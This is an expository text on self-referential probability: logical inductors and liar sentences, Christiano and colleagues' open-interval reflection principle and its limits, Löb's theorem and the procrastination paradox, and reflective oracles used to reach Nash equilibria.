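Convergence requires feedback. In the theorem Unbiasedness From Feedback, the weights are zero except on chosen days, which are far enough apart that a program can determine whether one chosen day's sentence is true before the next chosen day. The bias then converges to 0. The proof uses a trader that stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth on each chosen day's sentence and closes the bet on the next chosen day. By then the price is close to the truth value, so the trader's wealth would grow without limit if the bias kept returning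 to at least a fixed distance from zero on the same side.

The liar sentences can meet this condition if we count few enough of them. After counting χₙ, we wait until a program has had time to recalculate the price of χₙ, then count that day's liar sentence, and so on. The theorem implies that half of the counted sentences are true in the long run. It doesn't guarantee this for the full sequence, because new liar sentences keep arriving before the prover has settled the old ones.

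These theorems guarantee a logical inductor's behavior only in the limit and give no bound on how long convergence takes. The forecaster with soft bins had an explicit bound on her error after any number of days, but she learned each outcome immediately and faced a list of tests fixed in advance. A logical inductor faces every efficient trader and may wait years for a proof.

### Narrowing the window

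Recurring Calibration implies that the weights in the window from 0.4 to 0.5 have a finite sum. Every liar sentence given any weight in this window is true, so the frequency of truth is always 1, which lies outside the window, and the theorem allows this only if the sum is finite. The distances by which the prices fall below 1/2 must then have a finite sum too. A logical inductor therefore can't approach 1/2 from below as slowly as a price of 1/2 − 1/n on each day n, because the sum of those distances would be infinite.

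Making the window's edge steeper every day does not restore the paradox. Let δₙ be 2⁻ⁿ, so that on day n the window gives full weight to any price between 0.41 and 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ, once n is at least 7. The frequency is still 1, so the total weight must again be finite, and prices can fall in this range on only finitely many days. The same argument applies above 1/2, so from some day onwards the price of χₙ is always within 2⁻ⁿ of 1/2. If δₙ is 2 to the power −n² instead, the price eventually stays within that smaller distance of 1/2.

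The critic has to state the width before the market sets the price. On any single day the test is continuous, however steep, so at some price it gives almost no weight. Smooth calibration puts a fixed limit on the slope of its tests, but a logical inductor doesn't need one.

A fraction that is within 2 to the power −n² of 1/2, but not equal to it, needs a denominator with about n² binary digits. The same is true with any higher power of n in place of n². So on the days when χₙ is true, the number of digits in its price eventually exceeds every polynomial in n, and no efficient program could write the price down.

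The widths must be computable in polynomial time. If any computable widths were allowed, a slow program could calculate the price of χₙ and set δₙ to half its distance from 1/2 (or to 1 if the price is exactly 1/2). Every price below 1/2 and above the lower edge of the window would then have full weight. Infinitely many liar sentences have such prices, because otherwise the share of true sentences would tend to 0 while the price tended to 1/2, contradicting Recurring Unbiasedness. The window would therefore have infinite weight and a frequency of 1, and the paradox would return. The same trick lets a slow trader exploit any computable market.

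These difficulties arise only for the market whose prices the sentences mention. The online post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* considers sentences that one logical inductor prices near 1/2 and another prices near their truth values. Liar sentences about the first market are a natural candidate, since a slower market could calculate the first one's prices. The average of the two prices is about 3/4 for true sentences and 1/4 for false ones. A trader can gain about 25 cents per trade by buying the sentences priced near 3/4, which are all true, and selling those priced near 1/4, which are all false. Averaging two logical inductors can therefore produce a market that is neither calibrated nor a logical inductor.

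### A market's prices for claims about itself

The Introspection theorem deals with sentences about the market's own current prices. Let ψₙ state that the price of φₙ on day n lies strictly between aₙ and bₙ. Choose margins δₙ that shrink to zero and that a program can compute in polynomial time. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that

1. if the price of φₙ is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the price of ψₙ is above 1 − εₙ, and
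2. if the price of φₙ is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, the price of ψₙ is below εₙ.

Suppose ψₙ states that the price of φₙ is between 0.6 and 0.7, and the margin is 0.01. Late enough in the sequence, the market prices ψₙ near 1 if the price of φₙ is 0.65, and near 0 if it is 0.72. The theorem guarantees nothing if the price of φₙ is 0.695 or 0.705.

The proof resembles the one for the prices of liar sentences. For the first part, the trader buys ψₙ only when the price of φₙ is between aₙ and bₙ. A price in that range makes ψₙ true, so it never loses money.

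Without the margins, the theorem would be false. Its proof also covers one-sided claims, such as the claim that the price of χₙ is below 1/2, which is χₙ itself. If χₙ had a price of 0.499, the theorem without margins would require that price to be near 1, and if it had a price of 0.501, the theorem would require it to be near 0. With margins, the same reasoning eventually excludes every price except those within δₙ of 1/2, where the theorem does not apply.

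The market can still estimate its own price very accurately. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that its expectation of a sentence's current price approaches that price. It will assign a probability near 1 to the claim that χₙ has a price between 0.49 and 0.51, and will be uncertain only about which side of the threshold the price is on.

### Trusting later prices

A reasoner who will keep thinking should usually expect her later probabilities to be better than her present ones. Logical inductors satisfy a simple version of this requirement, in that the probability they assign to a sentence today is close to today's expected value of the probability they will assign to it on a chosen later day.

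A reasoner can expect her later probability for a sentence to equal her present one and still not trust her later self. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who gives a sentence φ a probability of 1/2. She believes that she will later work out whether φ is true and then react insanely, giving it a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Her expected later probability is therefore 1/2, but she believes that her later self will definitely be wrong.

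The Self-Trust theorem excludes this case. Let Q be the price that φₙ will have on the later day, let E be the market's expected value today, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For any threshold p and width δ,

E(φₙ · Ind_δ(Q > p)) ≥ p · E(Ind_δ(Q > p)),

apart from an error that tends to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives roughly the statement that the probability of φₙ, given a later price above p, is at least p. A market that thinks φₙ unlikely today would still give it at least 95% on the supposition that its later price will be above 95%. The insane reasoner fails the test at p = 0.9. She is certain that φ will not be both true and highly priced, so the left side is 0, while the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

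A liar sentence about the later price falsifies the simpler version, which uses the sharp condition that Q is at least p. Let φₙ be true exactly when Q is below 0.5. The market's expected value of Q is close to 0.5, so today's price of φₙ is also close to 0.5, and the market gives a probability of about 1/2 that Q will be at least 0.5. With p = 0.5, the sharp version would then require a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that φₙ is true and Q is at least 0.5. But these two claims contradict each other, so a logical inductor learns to give their conjunction a probability near 0.

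Garrabrant and colleagues call the sharp version "false and undesirable". Someone who learns exactly what the later price will be can work out whether φₙ is true, so her estimate can be more accurate than that price. If a rule made her defer to the price anyway, she would have to believe a sentence she can refute.

The continuous version holds for the same sentence. If p is 0.5 and Q is much closer to 0.5 than the width δ, then Ind_δ(Q > 0.5) and both sides are almost zero. If p is 0.49 and δ is 0.005, the indicator is 1, the left side is about 0.5 and the right side is 0.49.

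The conditional probability that a logical inductor assigns to φₙ depends on how precisely the condition specifies the later price. If the condition is that the price will be exactly 0.5, the probability is very low, because that price makes φₙ false. If the condition is only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, the probability is roughly 0.5, because the price could still fall on either side of 0.5.

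## The open-interval reflection principle in probabilistic logic

A logical inductor approaches its answers to liar sentences over many days. In 2013, four researchers looked instead for one fixed assignment of probabilities to all the sentences of a language, including sentences about that assignment. They wanted to get around a theorem Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s.

### Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem states that a language able to express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Suppose it had a formula True(x) that held of exactly the codes of its true sentences. The diagonal lemma would then supply a sentence that is true if and only if True does not hold of its code, which is a contradiction. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes the theorem as easy to prove in this way. Adding True to the language as a new symbol does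 not avoid the problem. A theory is inconsistent if it contains basic arithmetic and proves "φ if and only if True(φ)" for every sentence φ, including sentences with the new symbol.

Tarski's theorem also implies that arithmetic can't define the probabilities of a reasoner who is certain of every arithmetical truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions that give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If arithmetic could define such a function, "φ has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which the theorem rules out.

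Logicians usually respond to Tarski's theorem by defining truth for one language in a richer one, or by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed keeping sentences true or false but replacing the truth predicate with a probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that hosted their workshop, published an extract from their paper in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) and called the result a "loophole" in the theorem.

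### Coherent probabilities

Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic and can express statements about real numbers, as set theory can. Christiano and his colleagues add a symbol Pr to the language of T, so that "0.3 < Pr(φ) < 0.4" becomes a sentence about the code of φ. Pr is the language's symbol for P, a function outside the language that assigns probabilities to the sentences of the extended language.

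A complete theory contains either φ or its negation for every sentence φ, so a complete consistent theory describes one way everything could be. P is coherent if there is a probability distribution over complete consistent theories such that, for every φ, P(φ) is the chance of drawing a theory that contains φ. For example, if the distribution assigns chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three theories, and only the first and third contain φ, then P(φ) is 0.7.

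An equivalent definition doesn't mention theories. It requires that P give probability 1 to every logical truth, give equal probabilities to logically equivalent sentences, and satisfy

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Given such a P, we can draw a complete theory at random by going through all sentences in order and adding either the sentence or its negation, each with its probability under P conditional on the earlier choices. If P(A) = 0.6 and P(A and B) = 0.45, A enters the theory with probability 0.6. If A was added, B then enters with probability 0.75, so the theory contains both with probability 0.45.

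P must also give probability 1 to the axioms of T, and so to everything T proves. It can assign probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that T neither proves nor disproves. Unlike a logical inductor, it therefore can't represent uncertainty about a distant digit of π.

### The principle

Coherence alone does not connect Pr with P. A coherent P could give φ a probability of 0.9 and still be certain that Pr(φ) is 0.1. The reflection principle connects them. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

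if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.35, P must assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(φ) lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.3499 and 0.3501. P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(φ) is exactly 0.35. The interval's endpoints, a and b, can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the principle also covers probabilities of 0 and 1.

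Replacing "<" with "≤" makes the principle impossible to satisfy. Let L be the liar sentence with threshold 0.8. T proves that L holds if and only if Pr(L) < 0.8, so L and the sentence "Pr(L) < 0.8" have the same probability.

1. Suppose P(L) is below 0.8. Choose a rational number b between P(L) and 0.8. By the closed principle, P is certain that Pr(L) ≤ b and therefore certain of L, so P(L) is 1.
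2. Suppose P(L) is 0.8 or more. By the closed principle, P is certain that 0.8 ≤ Pr(L) ≤ 1 and therefore certain that L is false, so P(L) is 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. Intervals that include only their lower end fail for the same reason, and those that include only their upper end fail on the sentence that is true exactly when its probability is at most 0.8.

The open principle still rules out every value of P(L) below or above 0.8, by the same two arguments, so P(L) must be 0.8. Neither argument rules out 0.8 itself, because an open interval that starts or ends at 0.8 doesn't contain it, and so the principle doesn't require P to assign probability 1 to Pr(L) being on either side. Since L says that Pr(L) is below 0.8, P assigns that claim a probability of 0.8 and assigns the remaining 0.2 to Pr(L) being 0.8 or more. P still assigns probability 1 to Pr(L) being between 0.7999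 and 0.8001. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post announcing the result, gives the same answer for a threshold of 30%. The reasoner there thinks there is about a 30% chance that her probability is slightly below 30%, which would make the sentence true.

The theorem as first posted covered only sentences without Pr. A reader pointed out in the comments that this made it trivial, because P could give every sentence a probability of 0 or 1. The proof already covered the extended language, where liar sentences rule out such a P.

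### What P can get wrong about itself

The principle has a converse, with closed intervals:

if P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To prove it, suppose P(φ) < a. By the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(φ) < a, so it assigns probability 0 to the claim that a < Pr(φ) < b. The same argument applies if P(φ) > b. So if P assigns positive probability to the claim that a < Pr(φ) < b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

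The converse fails with open intervals. P assigns probability 0.8 to the claim that Pr(L) < 0.8, although P(L) is not below 0.8, and only 0.2 to the true claim that Pr(L) ≥ 0.8. A commenter on the announcement said that P accepts too many strict inequalities and too few non-strict ones. These errors occur only at the ends of intervals, and together they make the system consistent. Christiano replied that he would prefer exact statements but could accept the limitation, since he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code either.

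The introspection theorem for logical inductors needs margins around its intervals for a similar reason, but those margins shrink over time. Under the reflection principle, if an open interval contains the probability P assigns to a sentence, P assigns probability 1 to that fact, however narrow the interval is.

### Why such a P exists

The existence proof uses a set-valued map f on probability assignments. Let A be the set of all coherent P that give probability 1 to T. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of all Q in A that assign probability 1 to every sentence "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which a < P(φ) < b. These sentences correctly describe P's probabilities, but Q's own probabilities may differ. P satisfies the reflection principle exactly when P belongs to f(P), which makes P a fixed point of f.

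1. A is convex. If we toss a coin to decide which of two distributions to draw a theory from, the result is another distribution over theories, and it still gives probability 1 to T.
2. A is compact. Treat P as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and say that a sequence of such points converges if each coordinate does. By Tychonoff's theorem, the set of all such points is compact. Each condition for membership in A is an equation in finitely many coordinates and therefore survives limits, so A is a closed subset of a compact set.
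3. A and f(P) are not empty. T is consistent and its axioms do not mention Pr, so Pr can stand for any function, including P itself. Every sentence on the list is then true. Let Q be certain of the complete theory that describes this interpretation. Q belongs to f(P), and therefore to A.
4. f(P) is convex, because a mixture of two distributions that are both certain of a sentence is also certain of it.
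5. The graph of f is closed. Suppose Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ) for every n, while Pₙ approaches P and Qₙ approaches Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then Pₙ(φ) also lies between a and b from some n onwards, because the interval is open. From then on, Qₙ is certain that a < Pr(φ) < b. Q is the limit, so it is certain of this too, and therefore belongs to f(P).

The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a P that belongs to f(P). (Step 3 starts from some member P of A. To obtain the first one, let Pr stand for any function at all and take a distribution that is certain of the resulting theory.)

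Step 5 would fail with closed intervals. Suppose Pₙ(φ) is 0.5 − 1/n, so that every Qₙ assigns probability 1 to Pr(φ) < 0.5. In the limit P(φ) is 0.5, and the closed principle would require Pr(φ) ≥ 0.5 to have probability 1, but the limit of the Qₙ assigns it probability 0.

On the coordinate for the liar sentence L with threshold 0.8, f is the set-valued repair of the jump map. That repair needed an outside device to make L true at random. Here, L is either true or false in each complete theory, and the intermediate value measures uncertainty over which theory holds.

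Step 3 still works if T contains axioms about Pr that hold for every coherent function, such as the axiom that Pr is coherent. It can fail for axioms that hold only for some coherent functions. A comment on the announcement gives a set theory example based on Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Suppose an axiom says that there is a set S such that, for every x, the probability that x belongs to S equals the probability that x does not belong to itself. Substituting S for x shows that "S belongs to S" must have probability 1/2. Most coherent functions violate this, so they cannot serve as the interpretation of Pr, and the existence proof does not apply. The researchers hoped to develop a probabilistic set theory with axioms of this kind, but according to the announcement that work was at an even earlier stage.

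### Infinitesimal errors

P(L) is exactly 0.8, so L is false if Pr means the actual P. An outside observer who knows P can work this out, yet P gives L a probability of 0.8. In the theories that contain L, Pr(L) is less than 0.8. But P assigns probability 1 to Pr(L) exceeding 0.8 − 1/n, for every whole number n. The gap between Pr(L) and 0.8 in these theories must therefore be positive but smaller than 1/n for every n.

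An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. No ordinary real number is that small, but some models that satisfy all the axioms of arithmetic, called non-standard models, contain whole numbers larger than every ordinary one. The reciprocal of such a number is infinitesimal. P's uncertainty about L is uncertainty about whether Pr(L) falls short of 0.8 by an infinitesimal amount.

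*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that this affects far more than one sentence. The post uses a version of the logic for arithmetic whose language expresses rational bounds on probabilities instead of their exact values. It calls a complete theory standard if its numbers are the ordinary whole numbers and its bounds fit a function with ordinary real values. The post credits Benya Fallenstein with the theorem that a coherent P satisfying the reflection principle gives standard theories a total probability of 0.

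The proof needs only liar sentences. A liar sentence with threshold 0.99 has probability 0.99. Within a standard theory where it is true, its probability is an ordinary number below 0.99, so it falls short of 0.99 by more than 1/n for some whole number n. For each n, P gives probability 0 to a shortfall that large. There are countably many n, so all these theories together have probability 0. The other standard theories are among those where the liar sentence is false, which have total probability 0.01, so the standard theories have total probability at most 0.01. Repeating the argument with thresholds closer to 1 lowers this bound to 0.

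P is right about every open interval that contains one of its values, but it gives probability 0 to the whole class of standard theories, those in which its probabilities are ordinary numbers. The theory that describes P correctly is in that class.

The argument depends on countable additivity, under which a countable union of sets of probability 0 also has probability 0. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* also constructs a measure on the standard theories that satisfies the reflection principle but is only finitely additive. In this measure, the set of theories with a shortfall of more than 1/n has probability 0 for each n, but the union of these sets has probability 0.99. We therefore have to accept either infinitesimals in the theories or probabilities that are not countably additive.

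### P is not computable

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding P. The announcement called the theory nonconstructive for this reason and listed a computable version as future work. But no exact computable version is possible for coherent probabilities. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* states that no computable probability distribution can be coherent with respect to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some".

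If P gives probability 1 to the theorems of a theory like Peano arithmetic, no program can compute every P(φ) to within 1/4. The proof uses another liar sentence. Suppose such a program existed, and have it output "yes" if its estimate of P(φ) is at least 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every sentence the theory proves and "no" for every sentence the theory refutes. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence D is equivalent to the claim that the program outputs "no" for D. If the program does output "no" for D, the theory can prove that it does and so proves D, which means the program should have output "yes". If it outputs "yes", the theory refutes D, and the program should have output "no".

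This proof does not use the reflection principle, so weakening the principle would not make P computable. Logical inductors are computable because their prices on any given day need not be coherent. The prices become coherent only in the limit, which no program can compute.

### What P cannot believe about its own reflection

We stated the reflection principle from outside P, but we might also want P to assign high probability to it. We can express the principle as a single sentence in the extended language, which states that for every φ, a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1. Let C be the conjunction of this sentence and the statement that Pr is coherent and gives probability 1 to the theorems of T. Jessica Taylor proved that any coherent P satisfying the original principle must give C probability 0.

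The proof is short if we use liar sentences. Suppose P(C) is 0.1, and let L be the liar sentence with threshold 0.95.

1. From C, we can prove within the language that Pr(L) is 0.95. If Pr(L) were lower, the inner principle would give "Pr(L) < 0.95" a Pr of 1, so Pr(L) would be 1. If it were higher, Pr(L) would be 0.
2. If Pr(L) is 0.95, L is false. So C implies that L is false, and P must give "L is false" a probability of at least 0.1.
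3. By the outer principle, P(L) is 0.95, so P gives "L is false" a probability of only 0.05. This is a contradiction.

The same argument works for any positive value of P(C) if we choose a threshold above 1 − P(C).

P can still assign probability 1 to the claim that Pr is coherent, since the existence proof allows T to include that claim. It can also assign probability 1 to every instance of the looser inner principle that if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε") > 1 − ε. Suppose P assigns "a < Pr(φ) < b" a positive probability. By the converse, a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, so P(φ) lies strictly inside the wider interval, and P assigns probability 1 to "a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε". By the reflection principle, P then assigns probability 1 to the claim that this sentence has a Pr above 1 − ε. If P assigns "a < Pr(φ) < b" probability 0, the instance still has probability 1, because its condition is false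 with probability 1.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) found a related limit in a minimal theory of self-referential probability. The theory becomes inconsistent, again because of a liar sentence, if we add the rule that whenever a sentence has probability 1, the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The paper notes that this does not rule out models that obey the rule. The contradiction arises because the theory requires the added rule itself to have probability 1. Taylor's theorem gives a stronger limit for Christiano's P, which can't give its inner principle even a small positive probability.

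### Löb's theorem

According to the announcement, the researchers hoped to solve a problem about AI systems that build their own successors. Ideally, a system that reasons by proof could trust a successor with the same mathematical strength, but Löb's theorem is an obstacle. Under this theorem, any theory that proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" also proves φ. So a theory that proved this for "0 = 1" would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

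The natural probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails, because P can assign probability 1 to "if Pr(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" without assigning probability 1 to φ. The sentence "0 = 1" is a counterexample. P assigns it probability 0, so by the reflection principle P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(0 = 1) < 0.9". That statement implies "if Pr(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", so P assigns probability 1 to this conditional too.

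Löb's proof breaks down in the probabilistic setting because one of its steps, that whatever is provable is provably provable, holds only with some loss of precision. This loss can be as small as we like, but not zero. The proof constructs the sentence "if my probability is at least 0.9, then φ". With the loss of precision, we can derive only that φ follows if the sentence has a probability of at least, say, 0.91. This is slightly weaker than the sentence itself, so the proof can't continue.

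P can therefore trust its own judgments one at a time. For every sentence φ, it gives "if Pr(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" a probability of at least 0.9. If P(φ) is below 0.9, P is certain that the condition is false. Otherwise φ has a probability of at least 0.9, and the conditional is at least as probable as φ. According to the announcement, Löb's obstacle nevertheless remains unresolved until someone finds a computable version and shows how an agent would use it to modify itself.

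### The button that nobody presses

Even when P trusts each of its judgments, acting on them can go wrong if there are infinitely many decisions. Suppose someone has to press a button eventually, and it doesn't matter when. Each day, a new agent takes over who knows P and presses the button only if P gives a probability below 0.9 to the claim that a later agent will press it.

Let Eₙ be the sentence that someone presses the button after day n. The language describes the agents' rule in terms of Pr, so in T the agent on day n presses the button if and only if Pr(Eₙ) < 0.9.

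1. Suppose P(Eₙ) were below 0.9. A press on day n + 1 would make Eₙ true, so P would give such a press a probability below 0.9.
2. P(Eₙ₊₁) would then have to be at least 0.9. If it were lower, P would be certain that Pr(Eₙ₊₁) < 0.9, and therefore certain of a press on day n + 1.
3. But Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ, so P(Eₙ) would also be at least 0.9, which contradicts the assumption.

P(Eₙ) is therefore at least 0.9 on every day n. Every agent finds a later press likely enough, so no one ever presses the button.

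P can be certain that someone will press the button while giving probability 0 to a press on any day with an ordinary number. This is coherent because, in a non-standard theory, the press can happen on a day whose number is larger than every ordinary number. Fallenstein showed that Christiano's logic has this problem, known as the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the same failure in devices that researchers later derived from the logic.

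Systems that rely on proof fail in a similar way. In notes from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Yudkowsky describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if every theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only non-standard models. So if each agent in such a sequence trusts the next in this way, none of their theories can be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

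A deadline removes the problem. If the last agent works on day 100, T proves that no one presses the button after that day, so P(E₁₀₀) is 0 and the last agent presses it. The earlier agents don't press it, but they are right to expect a later press. The paradox therefore matters only for goals that agents can postpone forever. The reflection principle doesn't protect those goals, because it requires P to be accurate about its own values but doesn't require the button to be pressed on any ordinary day.

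## Reflective oracles

In Christiano's logic, a liar sentence is either true or false, and its probability measures uncertainty about which. A computer program can produce its result at random, so a program that behaves like a liar sentence can have a correct probability, which is the chance that it produces a given result.

### Two programs that read each other's code

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, Match, wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the other, Differ, wins it if they don't. Suppose both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each could predict the other exactly, no pair of choices would be possible, because the loser would have predicted the other's choice and switched. If each program instead tries to predict the other by running its code, both run forever.

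A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, does not help Match predict a Differ that also uses the oracle. Match could predict any ordinary program by checking with the oracle that the program stops and then running it. But the oracle works only for ordinary programs, which cannot call it.

Game theory lets the players randomize. If both play heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a game-theoretic description has to list all the players separately from the rest of the world. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted agents that could treat an opponent as an ordinary part of their environment, like a rock or a cloud.

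### The definition

The programs in this theory can flip coins with any rational bias and call an oracle O. The call O(M, p) asks whether program M returns 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a rational number from 0 to 1. M may itself call O. The oracle is reflective if, for every p and every program M that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1,

1. O(M, p) is always 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and
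2. O(M, p) is always 0 if M returns 1 with probability below p.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer 0 or 1, or choose between them at random with any odds. Separate calls are independent, even when the query is the same.

Let L be the liar program that calls O(L, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, L returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, L would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and q would be 0. So q must be 1/2, and L returns 1 exactly half the time.

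If the threshold is 0.8 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives q = 0.2, and the program returns 1 with probability 0.8. The oracle here serves as the outside device that the set-valued repair of the liar sentence needed to make the sentence true with probability exactly 0.8.

The probability q that the oracle answers 1 depends on how the program uses the answers. Let D be a program that calls O(D, 1/2) twice and returns 1 only if both answers are 0. Because the calls are independent, D returns 1 with probability (1 − q)². This must equal 1/2, so q is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

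L does not return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so the correct answer to the query O(L, 1/2) is no, but the oracle answers yes half the time. Like the reflection principle, the definition does not require correct comparisons when a probability equals the threshold.

Fallenstein and colleagues also extend the definition to programs that may run forever. The oracle must then answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. For a program that never halts, any answer is allowed. Agents with a reflective oracle can therefore put off pressing a button forever. Suppose each day's agent asks about a program that simulates the later days until someone presses the button and then returns 1. If the oracle always answers 1, no agent presses the button, the programs never halt, and the oracle still satisfies both conditions.

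### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses two functions. The function query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the call O(M, p), and eval(M) is a proposed value for the probability that M returns 1. Both can start as any functions with values between 0 and 1, so they need not be consistent with each other or with the programs. For each pair, Fallenstein and colleagues define a set of permitted updates (query′, eval′).

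The oracle must answer so that query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, 0 if eval(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p.

The rule for programs follows M for one step. If we count M's memory as part of the program, each step turns M into another program.

- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin and becomes N with chance r and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
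- If M halts and returns 0 or 1, eval′(M) is that number.
- If M makes a call that the oracle answers with 1 with probability q, and becomes N after a 1 and N′ after a 0, then eval′(M) = q·eval(N) + (1 − q)·eval(N′).

The last rule takes q from the function query and uses the same value whatever earlier calls returned, so it assumes that calls are independent.

A fixed point is a pair that is one of its own permitted updates. At a fixed point, following M for T steps shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M returns 0 within T steps. If M halts with probability 1, these bounds converge to the same value as T grows, so eval(M) is the true probability that M returns 1. The rule for query′ is then exactly the condition in the definition of a reflective oracle.

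We still need to check the conditions of Kakutani's theorem in its infinite-dimensional form. The space of all pairs is convex, and it is compact for the same reason as the space of probability assignments in Christiano's logic. Each rule either fixes a value or leaves it free within an interval, so every set of updates is non-empty and convex.

To show that the graph is closed, suppose that a sequence of pairs and a sequence of their permitted updates both converge. The rules for eval′ are continuous equations, so they still hold in the limit. If the limit of eval(M) is above or below p, then eval(M) is eventually on the same side of p, and query′(M, p) has the required value from then on. This is the same argument as for the open intervals of the reflection principle. If the limit is exactly p, any value of query′(M, p) is permitted.

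This last case is why the oracle's answer must be unrestricted at equality. Suppose the oracle had to answer 0 there, which would be accurate. Let eval(M) be 1/2 + 1/n at step n of the sequence. Then query′(M, 1/2) is 1 at every step, so its limit is 1. But eval(M) converges to 1/2, where the stricter rule would require 0, so the graph would not be closed. As in the set-valued repair of the liar sentence, Kakutani's conditions require allowing every value from 0 to 1 at equality, including the 1/2 that the liar program needs.

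The proof still works if we fix the oracle's answers to some queries in any way we like and require it to be reflective only on the others.

### Choosing an action with one query

An agent can't always compare two actions by simulating the results, because the simulated world may contain other agents who are simulating the agent. With a reflective oracle, one call is enough. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities of actions 0 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that simulates the world under each action and returns 1 with probability

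(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent calls O(E, 1/2) and takes the action matching the oracle's answer. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. An agent with more than two actions can compare each one with the best so far.

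The agent calls the oracle once and stops, so other programs can safely simulate it. These simulations vary the agent's own action but keep the rule that produces each opponent's action fixed, as in causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause.

Suppose Match and Differ both choose this way, with heads as action 1. Let m and d be the probabilities that Match and Differ play heads. Match wins with probability d if it plays heads and 1 − d if it plays tails. Its program E therefore returns 1 with probability d, and Differ's returns 1 with probability 1 − m. Match must play heads if d is above 1/2 and tails if d is below, while Differ must play heads if m is below 1/2 and tails if m is above.

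If m were above 1/2, Differ would always play tails, so Match would too, and m would be 0. If m were below 1/2, Differ would always play heads, so Match would too, and m would be 1. So m is 1/2. Then d must also be 1/2, because any other value would make m 0 or 1. The pair of sentences that illustrated Brouwer's theorem had the same structure but no solution, because they allowed no randomness at the threshold.

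Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, when agents choose by such queries, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on those queries. In a Nash equilibrium, a player never chooses an action worse than another and may mix in any way between equally good actions. The two conditions on the oracle impose the same requirements.

Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle, because we can fix the oracle's answers to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and use the existence proof to fill in its other answers. Suppose two drivers meet on a road and are safe only if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose independently, with probability 1/2 for each side. The drivers' reasoning is the same in all three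 cases, so the oracle determines which equilibrium they play.

### Building an oracle from a game

Fallenstein and colleagues also do the reverse and derive oracles from equilibria. They start with a finite set of queries in which each program calls the oracle at most B times, and only about queries in the set. Each query (M, p) has a player with two actions. Action 0 gives the player utility p. Action 1 gives utility equal to the probability that M returns 1 when the players' choices serve as the oracle's answers. In a Nash equilibrium, the player chooses 1 if this probability is above p, chooses 0 if it is below p, and may randomize if they are equal, which is the rule the oracle must follow.

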